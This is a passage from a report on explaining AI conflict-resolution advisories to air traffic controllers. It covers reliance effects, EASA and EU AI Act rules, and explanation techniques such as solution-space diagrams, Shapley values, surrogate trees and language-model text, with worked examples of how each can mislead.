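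Finally, an explanation may simply persuade the controller. A neat diagram or a fluent sentence can make an advisory seem well founded whether or not it is. The controller then becomes more willing to agree in general (*c* falls) but no better at spotting errors (*d′* stays the same). Tatasciore and colleagues cite several experiments in which people who received more information about an automated aid's reasoning agreed with it too readily, and rejected wrong advice only as often as before or less often.

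Persuasion can still improve decisions if controllers have been rejecting a lot of good advice. But telling them how often the tool is right could do the same, and would be more honest. Acceptance rates don't distinguish between the three effects, since any of them can raise the rates.

### A model of what to show

Many designers decide what to display with the help of the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which US Army researchers published in 2014. "Agent" here means the automated system. The model's three levels of information about the system correspond to the three parts of situation awareness (what is happening, what it means and what comes next). For an advisory about REK0365, they might look like this:

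- Level 1 covers aims and intentions. The tool is trying to keep the two aircraft at least 5 miles apart with as little extra distance as possible, and proposes turning REK0365 ten degrees left.
- Level 2 covers the reasoning. REK0365 is 60 knots faster and is catching up, and other aircraft occupy the levels above and below.
- Level 3 covers the projected outcome and its uncertainty. After the turn, the aircraft will pass 7 miles apart, give or take 1.5 miles because of the wind.

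An explanation can cover every topic in the model and still leave the advisory hard to check. REK0365 is faster whether or not ten degrees is enough, so citing its speed doesn't help the controller tell a good advisory from a bad one. The projected 7 miles is more useful because the controller can measure it, but if the projected trajectory is wrong, a measuring tool that uses it will give the same wrong answer.

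For another of their experiments with students and uncrewed vehicles, Tatasciore and colleagues built a display that did let the students check the software, which was right 80% of the time. The basic version showed how heavily the software weighted travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. The fuller version added bar charts of each vehicle's scores, with symbols for anything that had changed them, such as rain. If the software had not accounted for rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol was missing from the chart but still visible on the map.

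The researchers also included missions in which the software made a mistake of this kind but still recommended the right vehicle, so that noticing a flaw was not enough reason for the students to reject the advice. Controllers would also need to judge whether an error affects the advice, because a tool can have the wrong speed for an aircraft 40 miles away and still propose a good turn.

### How much should an explanation change the controller's mind?

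Suppose a tool is right nine times out of ten, so the odds that an advisory is right are 9 to 1 before the controller reads the explanation. The controller then finds the explanation convincing or unconvincing. Bayes' theorem, in its odds form, gives the new odds after a convincing one:

new odds = old odds × P(convincing | right) / P(convincing | wrong)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. If explanations look convincing for 90% of right advisories and 80% of wrong ones, it is 0.90 / 0.80 = 1.125. The odds rise from 9 to about 10.1, and the probability that the advisory is right rises from 90% to only 91%. If explanations look convincing for 90% of right advisories but only 20% of wrong ones, the ratio is 4.5, the odds rise to 40.5, and the probability to 97.6%. With 200 advisories, the two kinds of explanation compare as follows:

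| Explanation | Controller's impression | Right advisories | Wrong advisories | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (90% and 80%) | Convincing | 162 | 16 | 91% |
| Weak (90% and 80%) | Unconvincing | 18 | 4 | 82% |
| Informative (90% and 20%) | Convincing | 162 | 4 | 97.6% |
| Informative (90% and 20%) | Unconvincing | 18 | 16 | 53% |

When an informative explanation is unconvincing, the probability that the advisory is right falls from 90% to about 53%. Rejecting the advisory outright would therefore often be a mistake, but it deserves a closer look. A controller who closely examined only the advisories with unconvincing explanations would examine 34 and find 16 of the 20 wrong ones. With the weak explanations, the controller would examine 22 advisories, of which only 4 were wrong.

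The weak explanations would probably do better in an opinion survey, because controllers would find them convincing for 178 of the 200 advisories, against 166 for the informative ones. A designer who kept the version users found more convincing would therefore choose the worse one. To measure the likelihood ratio, researchers have to include wrong advisories and record how people react to the explanations that come with them.

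The calculation also has to start from what the controller already knows. If they have noticed on the radar that REK0365 is catching up, an explanation that points this out should not raise their confidence further.

### Is checking easier than solving the conflict?

Controllers scan each aircraft for a second or two, so an explanation that takes six seconds to read uses up the scanning time for three to six aircraft. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli et al., 2023) reports that controllers short of time generally prefer any workable solution and may not want to explore layers of information about it. It suggests that showing how far apart the advisory is meant to keep the aircraft would be enough in such cases. It recommends fuller explanations for tasks without time pressure, such as planning, and for cases where the controller and the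 tool would solve a problem differently.

They also suggest letting controllers choose what to see and when. This would save time, but controllers may not know when they need an explanation. In the uncrewed-vehicle experiments, students who could choose asked for the fuller display on 41% of missions, mostly the ones they found difficult. But a tool can also be wrong about a conflict that looks easy, and then the controller has no reason to ask for an explanation.

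Some researchers who study AI advice argue that explanations help only if they make checking an answer easier than solving the problem without the tool. If checking takes just as long, people may as well solve the problem themselves, or they will trust the tool without checking.

How far this limits explanations in air traffic control depends on the task. To check a proposed turn, a controller has to make sure that it separates the two aircraft and doesn't bring either too close to a third. Finding a turn unaided may mean going through several options, so checking a proposed one can save some work. But experienced controllers usually find a conflict easy to solve once they have noticed it, so an explanation can help only a little. An explanation could help more with a plan that adjusts many flights at once, like Falcon's, because the controller would struggle to produce such a plan alone.

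Conflict alerts are easy to check because each involves only two aircraft. Checking that a tool hasn't missed a conflict is much harder, because a sector with 15 aircraft contains 105 pairs, and a controller who compared them all would be repeating all of the tool's work. An explanation attached to an alert can't help, since a missed conflict produces no alert.

The argument is too strong if it covers learning as well as checking. A controller could study explanations after a shift or in a simulator, where reading time matters less. The argument also assumes that people want the best answer for the least effort. A controller who is legally responsible for the clearance may check an advisory even when that is slower than starting again.

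### What EASA means by explainability

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) drafts safety rules for European aviation, including air traffic control. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) described transparency and explainability as the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. The level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context. Under this description, a manual that described the weather in which a tool tends to fail would count, as would the reasons for a single advisory.

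According to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026), EASA distinguishes between explanations for developers, for end users, and for the people who govern and maintain the system afterwards. An engineer may want to know which inputs most influenced a neural network, while a controller needs an explanation in terms of aircraft and distances that makes sense within seconds.

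How much explanation a system needs also depends on what it does by itself. EASA's paper sets out four levels:

| Level | EASA's description, shortened | Possible example in air traffic control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user interaction or link to decisions | Software that sorts recorded flight data |
| 1 | Helps people gather information, analyse it or decide | A tool that proposes a heading |
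| 2 | Makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight | Software that issues routine clearances while a controller supervises |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | An agent that runs a whole sector |

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, adds sublevels. For example, at 1B the system supports a person's decision, while at 3B people cannot override it. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flying school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA did not expect any Level 2 system to be approved before 2035. If so, the rules will for some years mainly affect tools that leave the decision to the controller.

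### The proposal of November 2025

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a draft of new rules for public comment (a "notice of proposed amendment"). AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that the consultation would last three months and that EASA wanted AI systems to be "both technically reliable and operationally understandable". The draft applies across aviation, so it contains no separate rules for conflict advisories.

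EASA's draft proposal covers AI at Levels 1 and 2, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. It also covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer, and unsupervised learning, in which it finds patterns without labels. The draft leaves reinforcement learning for later, although many researchers use it to train programs that resolve conflicts between aircraft.

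EASA told Halldale that explainability and human-centred design should ensure that operators understand a system's limitations and can intervene safely. Organisations would have to define performance indicators, detect deviations and keep records that investigators can trace. EASA would also initially limit how critical AI's functions could be, and would not let certified systems keep learning in operation. Developers would retrain models offline and introduce each update through a documented process. A tool's weaknesses would then change only with an update, so controllers who heard about the update would know to look for new weaknesses.

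The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter standard. It told Halldale that black-box systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses if people cannot understand or trace their inputs, processing and decisions. Taken literally, this would exclude most neural networks, however well they performed. EASA describes explainability as giving people enough information to use and oversee a system, which a developer might be able to do without making every calculation readable.

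The pilots have a point about traceability, though. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains why the main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, doesn't fit neural networks. Developers normally trace each requirement through the design to the code that implements it, but they can't do this for a trained network because its behaviour comes from data and training. An explanation on a controller's screen doesn't replace that traceability. EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment, has been writing a separate AI standard, ED-324, with a target date of December 2026.

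### What followed in 2026

The November draft was the first of two proposals. The second would adapt the general framework to the existing rules for each area of aviation, including those for air traffic services. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) scheduled consultation on the second proposal for the first quarter of 2026 and final decisions on both for 2027.

The second proposal seems to be late. The September paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities lists EASA's recent AI publications, including the first proposal but not the second. The same month, Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, described the agency as "moving toward" requirements for specific areas.

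On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its AI concept paper, a technical document that prepares for future rules, and took comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules and knowledge) and Level 3 applications, so it covers far more of the experimental conflict-resolution tools than the November draft. Because it is guidance, developers don't yet have to follow it.

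### How the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. These affect air traffic control indirectly, because Article 108 requires the European Commission to take them into account when it adopts certain aviation rules, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 for that purpose.

Two of the Act's requirements directly concern reliance. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to override it and to remain aware that they may rely on it too much. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller that links EASA's guidance to the Act, shows that the agency moved overreliance from its ethics assessment to human factors.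 That seems right, because human factors specialists routinely test how people perform with a system.

According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation amending the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026 and also changed the EU's main aviation safety law. The European Parliament's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the aviation changes as minor amendments to make sure that the high-risk requirements apply consistently.

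### The American approach

The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. Like EASA, the FAA favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses, and distinguishes between models that stay fixed after training and models that keep learning. It relies on the existing aviation safety system and industry standards. It also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, and treats it as a tool for which people remain responsible. The roadmap is a plan and has no counterpart to the numbered explainability objectives in EASA's guidance.

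EASA writes rules for air traffic services that other organisations provide, whereas the FAA runs the American service itself. When the FAA introduced SMART, it was both the safety authority and the customer. The White House guidance that House members cited in their letter about SMART applies to the government's own use of AI. It requires testing, impact assessment and training, but an agency could do all three without finding out whether explanations help its staff make better decisions.

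### Do regulators ask for evidence of better decisions?

EASA's guidance requires evidence about explanations, and one of its objectives, EXP-17, concerns their validity. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) describes how developers intend to meet this objective for their digital twin of UK en-route airspace, a simulation that AI agents can control. The simulation can display an agent's plans as flight strips, the paper or electronic slips on which controllers keep track of each flight. People then judge the plans as part of assessing how well the agent plans.

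This could show that experts understand the plans and find them sensible. To find out whether experts spot bad plans more often with the strips than without them, the developers would also have to include bad plans and compare the two conditions.

EASA's paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities warns that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests asking applicants how they have dealt with explanations, override and training, and whether the human role is realistic in abnormal conditions. A demanding regulator could use these questions to insist on a trial that includes wrong advisories, but an applicant could also answer them with a description of the display and a training plan. Neither the questions nor the published objectives on explanation explicitly require applicants to compare decisions made with and without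 explanations.

Regulators may have good reason to leave this open. They often set a goal and let applicants choose how to meet it, and safety depends on how well the controller and the tool perform together. If they perform well enough, a useless explanation takes up screen space but does little other harm.

That case is weaker if the safety assessment relies on the controller to catch the tool's errors. EASA proposes less scrutiny for some AI tools if someone fully and independently verifies their output. A controller who reads the tool's explanation and agrees with it has not independently verified the output. If an assessment is based on controllers catching 80% of wrong advisories, and a persuasive explanation lowers the figure to 60%, twice as many wrong advisories will get through, even though the tool is as accurate as before.

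## Which explanation techniques have been built for air traffic control, and how do they work?

If a safety assessment relies on controllers to catch a tool's errors, the explanations they read should be faithful, meaning that they describe the computation that produced the tool's output. A faithful explanation can still accompany a wrong advisory. If a tool has the wrong speed for REK0365, an exact account of its calculation will contain that speed, which gives the controller a chance to notice the error. An unfaithful explanation gives the controller a reason that played no part in the advisory, even if the advisory is right. One test of faithfulness is to change the factor that the explanation presents as decisive, run the tool again and see whether its output changes.

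### The solution-space diagram

Designers can show the traffic problem itself instead of the tool's reasoning. A solution-space diagram, for example, shows which headings and speeds would keep an aircraft clear of the others. Participants in the MUFASA experiment had a display of this type. In *Human-interpretable Input for Machine Learning in Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2021), Nunes, Borst and colleagues proposed using the same diagram as both a display for controllers and the input to MAHALO's learned models.

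The calculation needs the position and velocity of each aircraft, and assumes that they fly straight at a steady speed. Suppose aircraft A is at (0, 0), flying east, and aircraft B is at (40, −40), flying north at the same level, with coordinates in nautical miles. Both fly at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute, so both will reach the point (40, 0) after 5 minutes.

Let **r** be B's position relative to A, and **v** its velocity relative to A. After *t* minutes, B's relative position is **r** + *t***v**, and the square of the distance between the aircraft is

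**r**·**r** + 2*t*(**r**·**v**) + *t*²(**v**·**v**)

The dot means multiplying the two east components, multiplying the two north components and adding the results. The distance is smallest when

*t* = −(**r**·**v**) / (**v**·**v**)

Here **r** = (40, −40) and **v** = (0, 8) − (8, 0) = (−8, 8). So **r**·**v** = −640, **v**·**v** = 128 and *t* = 5. At that moment **r** + 5**v** = (0, 0), so the aircraft collide.

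Now let A turn 10 degrees left. Its velocity becomes (7.88, 1.39), so **v** = (−7.88, 6.61), **r**·**v** is about −580 and **v**·**v** about 106. The closest approach comes after 5.5 minutes, when B is 3.2 miles west and 3.8 miles south of A, or 4.9 miles away. Other turns work out in the same way:

| A's turn | Closest approach | Time until then | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 miles | 5.0 minutes | Collision |
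| 10° left | 4.9 miles | 5.5 minutes | A passes in front of B, slightly too close |
| 10° right | 4.9 miles | 4.6 minutes | A passes behind B, slightly too close |
| 15° left | 7.4 miles | 5.8 minutes | A passes in front of B |
| 15° right | 7.4 miles | 4.4 minutes | A passes behind B |

Because the two speeds are equal, the closest approach after a turn of *θ* degrees is 56.6 × sin(*θ*/2), where 56.6 miles is the current distance between the aircraft. This equals 5 miles when *θ* is 10.1 degrees, so the forbidden headings extend just over 10 degrees either side of A's current heading. If the controller waits two minutes, the aircraft will be closer together and the forbidden range will grow to about 17 degrees either side.

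The diagram extends this to every combination of heading and speed. Each point is a velocity that A might fly, with its direction from the centre giving the heading and its distance giving the speed. To find the forbidden velocities, the software draws two lines from A that just touch a 5-mile circle around B. If A's velocity relative to B points into the wedge between those lines, the aircraft will lose separation. The software then shifts the wedge by B's velocity, which turns relative velocities into actual ones, and removes any part outside A's speed range. It adds another wedge for each additional aircraft.

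A controller would see a ring with a shaded zone across A's present heading. A 15-degree turn lies just outside the zone. To leave the zone by changing speed alone, A would have to fly below about 400 knots or above about 575. If A can fly only between 440 and 500 knots, the shading therefore fills the whole width of the ring at that heading.

The diagram can mislead because it considers only a single manoeuvre, held indefinitely. Suppose a third aircraft, C, is flying alongside A at the same speed and level, 20 miles to its right. If A turned 15 degrees right and held that heading, it would pass 2.6 miles from C after about nine and a half minutes. The diagram therefore marks that turn as forbidden, along with every other right turn up to about 29 degrees. But A will have passed B after 4.4 minutes, and the controller could then return A to its original heading with C still almost 11 miles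 away. The diagram rules out this workable solution, which many controllers prefer because it takes A behind B. The diagram can also show a heading away from the route as free when the aircraft would have no free heading back.

Nunes and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and point out that the diagram leaves out altitude. The original version also didn't show how soon an aircraft would lose separation, but designers can add this with colours. Errors in the data are harder to fix because they affect both the diagram and the advisory. If B is flying 30 knots faster than the tool assumes, a 15-degree left turn by A gives 5.2 miles of separation, not 7.4.

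Tuor, in *Designing Explanations for AI-driven Trajectory Predictions*, describes a prototype that displays uncertainty by drawing where an aircraft is likely to be at successive moments as fields of probability. These fields could show a controller that a predicted separation of 7 miles is less certain than it looks. But the overlap between two fields isn't the probability of a conflict. If both aircraft are in the same unexpected wind, the errors in their predicted positions may partly cancel out, and separate fields can't show that.

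When a tool resolves conflicts by this geometry, the diagram is a faithful explanation. It is a less faithful explanation of a learned model. The neural networks that Nunes and colleagues describe receive a cropped 128-by-64-pixel picture of the diagram, rotated so that the aircraft's current heading points up, and output a change of heading. The controller therefore sees roughly what the network received and can check whether its advisory avoids the shaded zone. The picture doesn't show why the network chose left over right. To explain that choice, the MAHALO team planned to add a short text, stating for example that one solution causes a smaller detour than another.

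### Mapping the options that an algorithm tried

Some programs search through many possible solutions, and a display can show the controller what they tried. The European project ARTIMATION did this with a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on evolution. Each candidate solution is a set of trajectories for all the aircraft involved (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2022, *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm*). The algorithm scores candidates by how long any conflicts last, how long the trajectories are and how many instructions the controller would have to give. It keeps mostly the best candidates, plus a few others for variety, then alters some at random, combines parts of others and repeats.

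The project's simplest display, which the researchers call the black box, shows only the winning solution, with the instructions in order along each path and the smallest distance between the aircraft in yellow. Their heat map also shows the trajectories that the algorithm explored. The software blurs each one slightly with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) filter and adds them up, so areas that more trajectories cross are darker. Green areas come from safe candidates and red areas from candidates with conflicts. In one example, the map shows that one aircraft can continue or turn left, while two others must turn left. The point where green changes to red shows how long the controller can wait before turning each aircraft.

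The map is faithful in that it uses the algorithm's real search. But a genetic algorithm searches mostly near solutions that already score well, so dark green partly shows where it searched most. A blank area may be dangerous, or the algorithm may never have searched it.

Adding up the trajectories also hides which ones belong together. In the example with A and B, either a 15-degree left turn by A or a 15-degree right turn by B would, on its own, keep the aircraft 7.4 miles apart. A map could colour both paths green, since each belongs to a safe candidate, but if the controller ordered both turns, the aircraft would collide after about seven minutes. A controller who takes only the algorithm's proposal avoids this problem, but the map is meant to show how far the trajectories can safely change. It would be safer to redraw the map for B as soon as the controller chose a turn for A.

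The third display, the storyboard, shows the solution as a sequence of pictures. It first shows where each aircraft is after each instruction. It may then show an alternative that also works but is less efficient. Finally, a "limit solution" shows what the controller would have to do if they didn't act at once. A later paper by Hurter, Degas and colleagues, *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, describes the limit solution in a caption as one that comes close to the minimum separation.

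The storyboard keeps the trajectories of each solution together, so it avoids the heat map's main fault. Its weakness is that the software chooses which alternatives to show, and the controller can't see the ones it left out. The proposal looks better beside a single poor alternative than beside three good ones. Neither display shows how the algorithm weighed a longer detour against an extra instruction, which may be what the controller disagrees with.

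### Relevant aircraft and plans

Project Bluebird's displays show which other aircraft made a clearance necessary and what happens next. When the controller selects an aircraft, coloured circles mark the traffic that constrains it, magenta lines show Falcon's plan, and a scrolling list records recent clearances.

Hawk and Falcon circle aircraft for different reasons. Procter and colleagues explain that Hawk marks any aircraft at risk of losing separation with the selected one. Falcon first looks for the most efficient plan for an aircraft entering the sector, and marks any aircraft in its way. It then marks any aircraft in the way of those, and so on, before optimising all the plans together. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), each plan is a series of waypoints and flight levels, which an evolutionary algorithm adjusts to meet requirements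 for safety, exit conditions and efficiency.

These displays are faithful because they show the aircraft and plans that the agents use in their own computation. That makes them useful for finding faults. In one session, Hawk had marked an aircraft as relevant because another was gaining on it at 12 knots. At that rate the gap closes by one nautical mile every five minutes, so the controllers could tell that Hawk was far too cautious.

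Falcon's circle may mark an aircraft several steps removed from the selected one without showing the chain between them, so the controller might look for a direct conflict and find none. Hawk doesn't plan beyond its next clearance, but a controller who sees a series of sensible clearances could infer that it does, and might then expect a second turn that Hawk hasn't calculated.

### Replaying a decision

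Mallard, the Bluebird agent that simulates each plan before issuing a clearance, can keep a fuller record because it works through explicit steps. Kent and colleagues describe how it sorts each conflict into one of 36 classes (4 × 3 × 3), based on whether the aircraft are level, climbing or descending, the angle between their paths, and which is faster. Each class has a ranked list of remedies, such as moving both aircraft into parallel lanes. Mallard also traces the conflict back to the instruction that put the aircraft on a dangerous path, so it can replace that part of the plan and keep the rest.

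Users can view this record in two displays. A plan inspector lists an aircraft's future instructions with the condition that triggers each one, such as "resume the route once the other aircraft has passed". A conflict history lets the user step back and forth along a timeline to see the conflict, its class, the chosen remedy and the resulting change of plan. In one illustration, it shows a descending aircraft that would pass too close to another in about 13 minutes.

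This record is the most faithful of the explanations because it consists of the program's own steps. A user can still read too much into it, because Mallard accepts the first complete safe plan it finds. If the history shows that Mallard chose a descent, it may have done so only because the descent came earlier on its list of remedies and worked, without ever testing a climb. The record also includes any mistake in the simulation, and it can't show whether the remedies were ranked sensibly.

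### Attributing an output to its inputs

Because a neural network has no readable steps to replay, feature attribution explains its output by giving each input (a "feature") a share of the credit. A common method uses the Shapley value, which was developed in game theory to divide a team's earnings among its members.

Suppose a learned model gives a conflict-risk score out of 100, and the question is how much two features contribute to it: that the aircraft are at the same level, and that the one behind is faster. The software runs the model with each feature either present or replaced by a neutral value:

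| Same level | Faster aircraft behind | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10 |
| No | Yes | 20 |
| Yes | No | 30 |
| Yes | Yes | 80 |

The contribution of speed depends on when it joins. Added first, it raises the score from 10 to 20. Added after level, it raises the score from 30 to 80. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

speed: ½(20 − 10) + ½(80 − 30) = 30

level: ½(30 − 10) + ½(80 − 20) = 40

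Hamm (2026), in *Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control*, used Shapley values to show which aircraft most influenced an agent's decisions. For example, if there are two aircraft, the starting score is 10 and the full score is 80, the two aircraft's values add up to the difference, 70. The controller might see these values as two bars, or as two aircraft in different shades of red.

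Controllers could easily misread the bars. Matching the speeds would lower the risk from 80 to 30, but a controller who sees a value of 30 for speed might expect the risk to fall only to 50. Most of the danger comes from the combination of the two features, and the Shapley value splits that part equally between them. The values also depend on the choice of neutral value. If the features are aircraft, the designer must decide whether "absent" means deleting an aircraft or moving it somewhere harmless, and the model may behave oddly in a situation that was not in its training data. The number of combinations doubles with each feature, reaching 32,768 with 15 aircraft, so practical tools often estimate the values from a sample.

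Saliency maps take less computation. The software calculates the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when each input changes slightly, and shows inputs with larger gradients as more important. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* applies this to one simulated aircraft that must cross a 40-mile square without entering a central circular no-fly zone. At each step, the agent's network estimates the future reward for turning 5 degrees left, turning 5 degrees right or flying straight on, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. A bar chart shows the gradient of that estimate for the aircraft's position, its heading, its distance from the target and the centre of the no-fly zone.

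The bars for the no-fly zone peaked as the aircraft passed it, and the bar for the target dominated near the end. The researchers interpreted this as a shift from safety to reaching the goal. However, the zone was always in the same place, so the network could not learn what a different location would mean, and its response to moving the zone slightly may be arbitrary. The aircraft's position also determines its distance from the fixed target, so the network could rely on either input. The bars would differ depending on which it used, even if the flight path were the same.

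Another problem is that the gradient measures what affects the best action's estimated value, while a controller wants to know why that action was chosen over the others. If being a mile closer to the target raises the estimates for all three actions by 10 points, distance gets a tall bar even though it has no effect on the choice. The gradient of the difference between the two highest estimates would come closer to explaining the choice.

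Researchers seldom test such maps systematically. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that researchers usually make the maps for one trained agent in a few situations and interpret them by eye. Someone working this way can easily find a plausible explanation in a map, particularly if they already know what the agent should be doing.

Some networks contain numbers that look like ready-made attributions. One network in TAPAS, a European project on automation and explanation, proposes resolutions for conflicts. For each aircraft, it computes a score for every conflicting aircraft and turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 100%. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, would become weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. *Automating the Resolution of Flight Conflicts* (Vouros, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2022) includes a heat map of these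 weights among the information for controllers when an aircraft has several conflicts.

The network does use these weights in its computation, but they control how information is mixed partway through, and later layers can still amplify or discard that information. The weights are also relative, so an aircraft with a weight of 67% is not necessarily dangerous. The network compares only aircraft that are already in conflict, so the map omits aircraft that are safe now but would be in conflict after a turn. The system lists these new conflicts separately.

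### Making the learned agent easier to read

Hamm also tried two ways of explaining a reinforcement-learning agent without dividing up credit. One, an action heat map, shows what the agent would do across a range of situations. For example, the software might move another aircraft to each point on a grid, keep everything else fixed, and colour the point according to the agent's action. A user can see where the agent switches from flying straight to turning, and spot where it switches too late. The colours are the agent's actual outputs, so the map is faithful for the situations it covers. But it can vary only two or three things at once, and the pattern may change completely when a third aircraft appears.

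The other approach changes the agent itself. Hamm divided it into specialised "experts", with readable rules that determine whether following the route or avoiding other traffic takes priority. The display shows which expert is active. This faithfully explains the switch between experts, but a neural network may still set the size of the turn.

### Imitating a complex model with a simpler one

A surrogate is a simple model that developers train to reproduce the outputs of a complex one. The usual choice is a decision tree, which reaches an answer by applying a series of tests to the input. TAPAS used surrogate trees for planning traffic flows in Spain. *Explaining deep reinforcement learning decisions in complex multiagent settings* (Kravaris, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes how these trees work.

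The complex model treats each flight as an agent. Every 10 simulated minutes, a network estimates the value of holding the flight on the ground for a further 0 to 10 minutes to avoid hotspots, where traffic exceeds a sector's capacity. The researchers recorded these estimates over 400 simulated runs and trained a decision tree for each of the 11 possible delays to predict them. The software follows the flight's path through the tree for the chosen delay and lists the conditions along it as supporting arguments. It takes counterarguments from the tree for another delay.

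One flight received an extra minute of delay. The arguments for this included its three hotspots, the times of the first and third, the minute of delay it already had and the 19 minutes it would spend in its first sector. The arguments against also included the existing minute of delay and the time of the third hotspot. The same facts appear on both sides because a path through the decision tree only shows how the tree sorted the flight into a group. It doesn't show whether each fact counted for or against the extra delay.

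Kravaris and colleagues also treat the order of the conditions as their order of importance. But a tree tests the same condition first for every flight, so that condition reflects what best separates flights in general and may hardly matter for a particular flight.

To measure fidelity, the researchers counted how often the option with the highest value according to the trees was the one the network chose. They report high fidelity. This measure has three weaknesses:

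- If the network chose no extra delay in 90% of cases, a surrogate that always answered "no delay" would score 90% and explain nothing.
- A score of 95% still leaves 50 mismatches in every 1,000 decisions. The software takes its arguments from the tree for the network's choice, so it could present a fluent case for an option that the trees themselves rate lower than another.
- Matching answers don't prove matching reasons. If a sector is always crowded in the morning, the network may respond to the crowding and the tree to the time of day. They will agree until the traffic pattern changes.

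The amount of detail is a separate problem. One flight's 100-minute delay built up through 23 decisions, each with its own arguments. The software puts them in a table so that planners can look for inconsistencies. But Kravaris and colleagues concede that the explanations will be very difficult for people to understand fully, because thousands of flights affect one another.

The TAPAS conflict tool uses two tables instead of surrogate trees. Valle, Lema and colleagues say in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain* that it has no separate component for explaining the system's decisions. The first table shows controllers the aircraft involved, their altitudes, the time to closest approach and the predicted separation, with red bars for severity. The second ranks possible clearances by how likely they are to solve the problem. The design Vouros and colleagues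 describe also includes the extra distance and any new conflicts that each action would cause.

These figures come from projecting trajectories forward, so they don't show why the network preferred one action. They may still be more useful, because a controller can compare a predicted separation with the radar picture but has nothing to compare an attention weight with. The main risk is that the table will give precise but wrong figures, because the projection assumes steady speeds and can be wrong about a flight's intended path.

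### Explanations in words

Software can also explain an advisory in sentences. The most reliable method is to insert calculated values into a fixed template, because each statement is then as accurate as the calculation behind it. For example, a template might produce "Turn A 15° right. Passes behind B. Closest approach 7.4 miles."

Language models can produce more varied text and answer questions. Andriuškevičius and Sun (2024), in *Automatic Control With Human-Like Reasoning*, explored language-model agents that interact with a simulated traffic environment and can explain their decisions in words. The same model produces both the action and the reasons, but the reasons it gives may not be what led to the action. If the model's explanation for turning an aircraft is that the aircraft was the faster of two, a researcher can swap the speeds and see whether the model now turns the other one.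 Without such tests, a researcher can't tell whether the explanation is just a plausible account that the model would have given for either choice.

How well a language model words a message is a poor guide to whether the message is right. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in the controller's role, using a transcript of a light aircraft's flight around San Francisco Bay. The models reliably reproduced the form of controllers' speech but fell short on its operational content. One answered "Roger" when it should have ended the radar service and given the pilot the frequency for Hayward. It had settled into a pattern of simply acknowledging messages, and it gave the right answer when the researchers replaced its earlier replies with the real controller's.

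The study tested radio transmissions rather than explanations. Newer models than the ones it used, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, may also do better. Even so, a safer design would let the language model choose the wording and answer follow-up questions, while a separate program supplied all the numbers and checked the finished text against them.

### Live control, training and later review

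Besides being quick to read and check, an explanation for live control has to leave the radar picture visible, which is a problem for heat maps that cover the traffic in colour. In training, an instructor can pause a scenario, alter one aircraft's speed and run the tool again, and after a real event the outcome is known. These differences suggest the following uses:

| Technique | Source of the information | Best suited to |
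|---|---|---|
| Solution-space diagram | Positions and velocities | Live control, at a single level |
| Relevant aircraft and plans | The agent's own computation | Live control, for one selected aircraft at a time |
| Table of conflicts and predicted effects | Projected trajectories | Live control |
| Heat map of explored trajectories | The algorithm's search | Training |
| Storyboard | A few selected solutions | Training and review |
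| Replayable conflict history | The agent's recorded steps | Training and review |
| Shapley values, saliency and attention maps | Sensitivities or weights in a learned model | Testing by developers |
| Action heat map | The agent's outputs in varied situations | Testing and training |
| Surrogate tree | An imitation of the model | Flow planning, certification and review |
| Generated text | Calculated values or a language model | Live control if short and calculated, otherwise review |

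Some designers favour keeping the most detailed explanations for uses other than live control. Kent and colleagues propose the detailed history and plan inspector for training and validation. During live control, controllers would see only the planned trajectories, the clearances ready to issue and any conflict alerts with suggested solutions, but could call up the reasoning if they wanted it. TAPAS gave its fullest explanations to flow planners, who work a day ahead, and not to controllers, who have only minutes to act. After trying detailed displays with controllers and students, Hurter and colleagues came to see them as more promising for training.

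Faithfulness matters at least as much when an explanation is used outside the operations room. An unfaithful explanation may spoil one decision during live control, but in training it can teach a false rule that the controller then applies to thousands of advisories. For example, a planner who learned from a surrogate tree that the tool responds to the time of day, when it really responds to crowding, would check its morning proposals closely but accept those for an unusually busy evening with little scrutiny.

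## Have explanations improved controllers' trust or decisions in trials?

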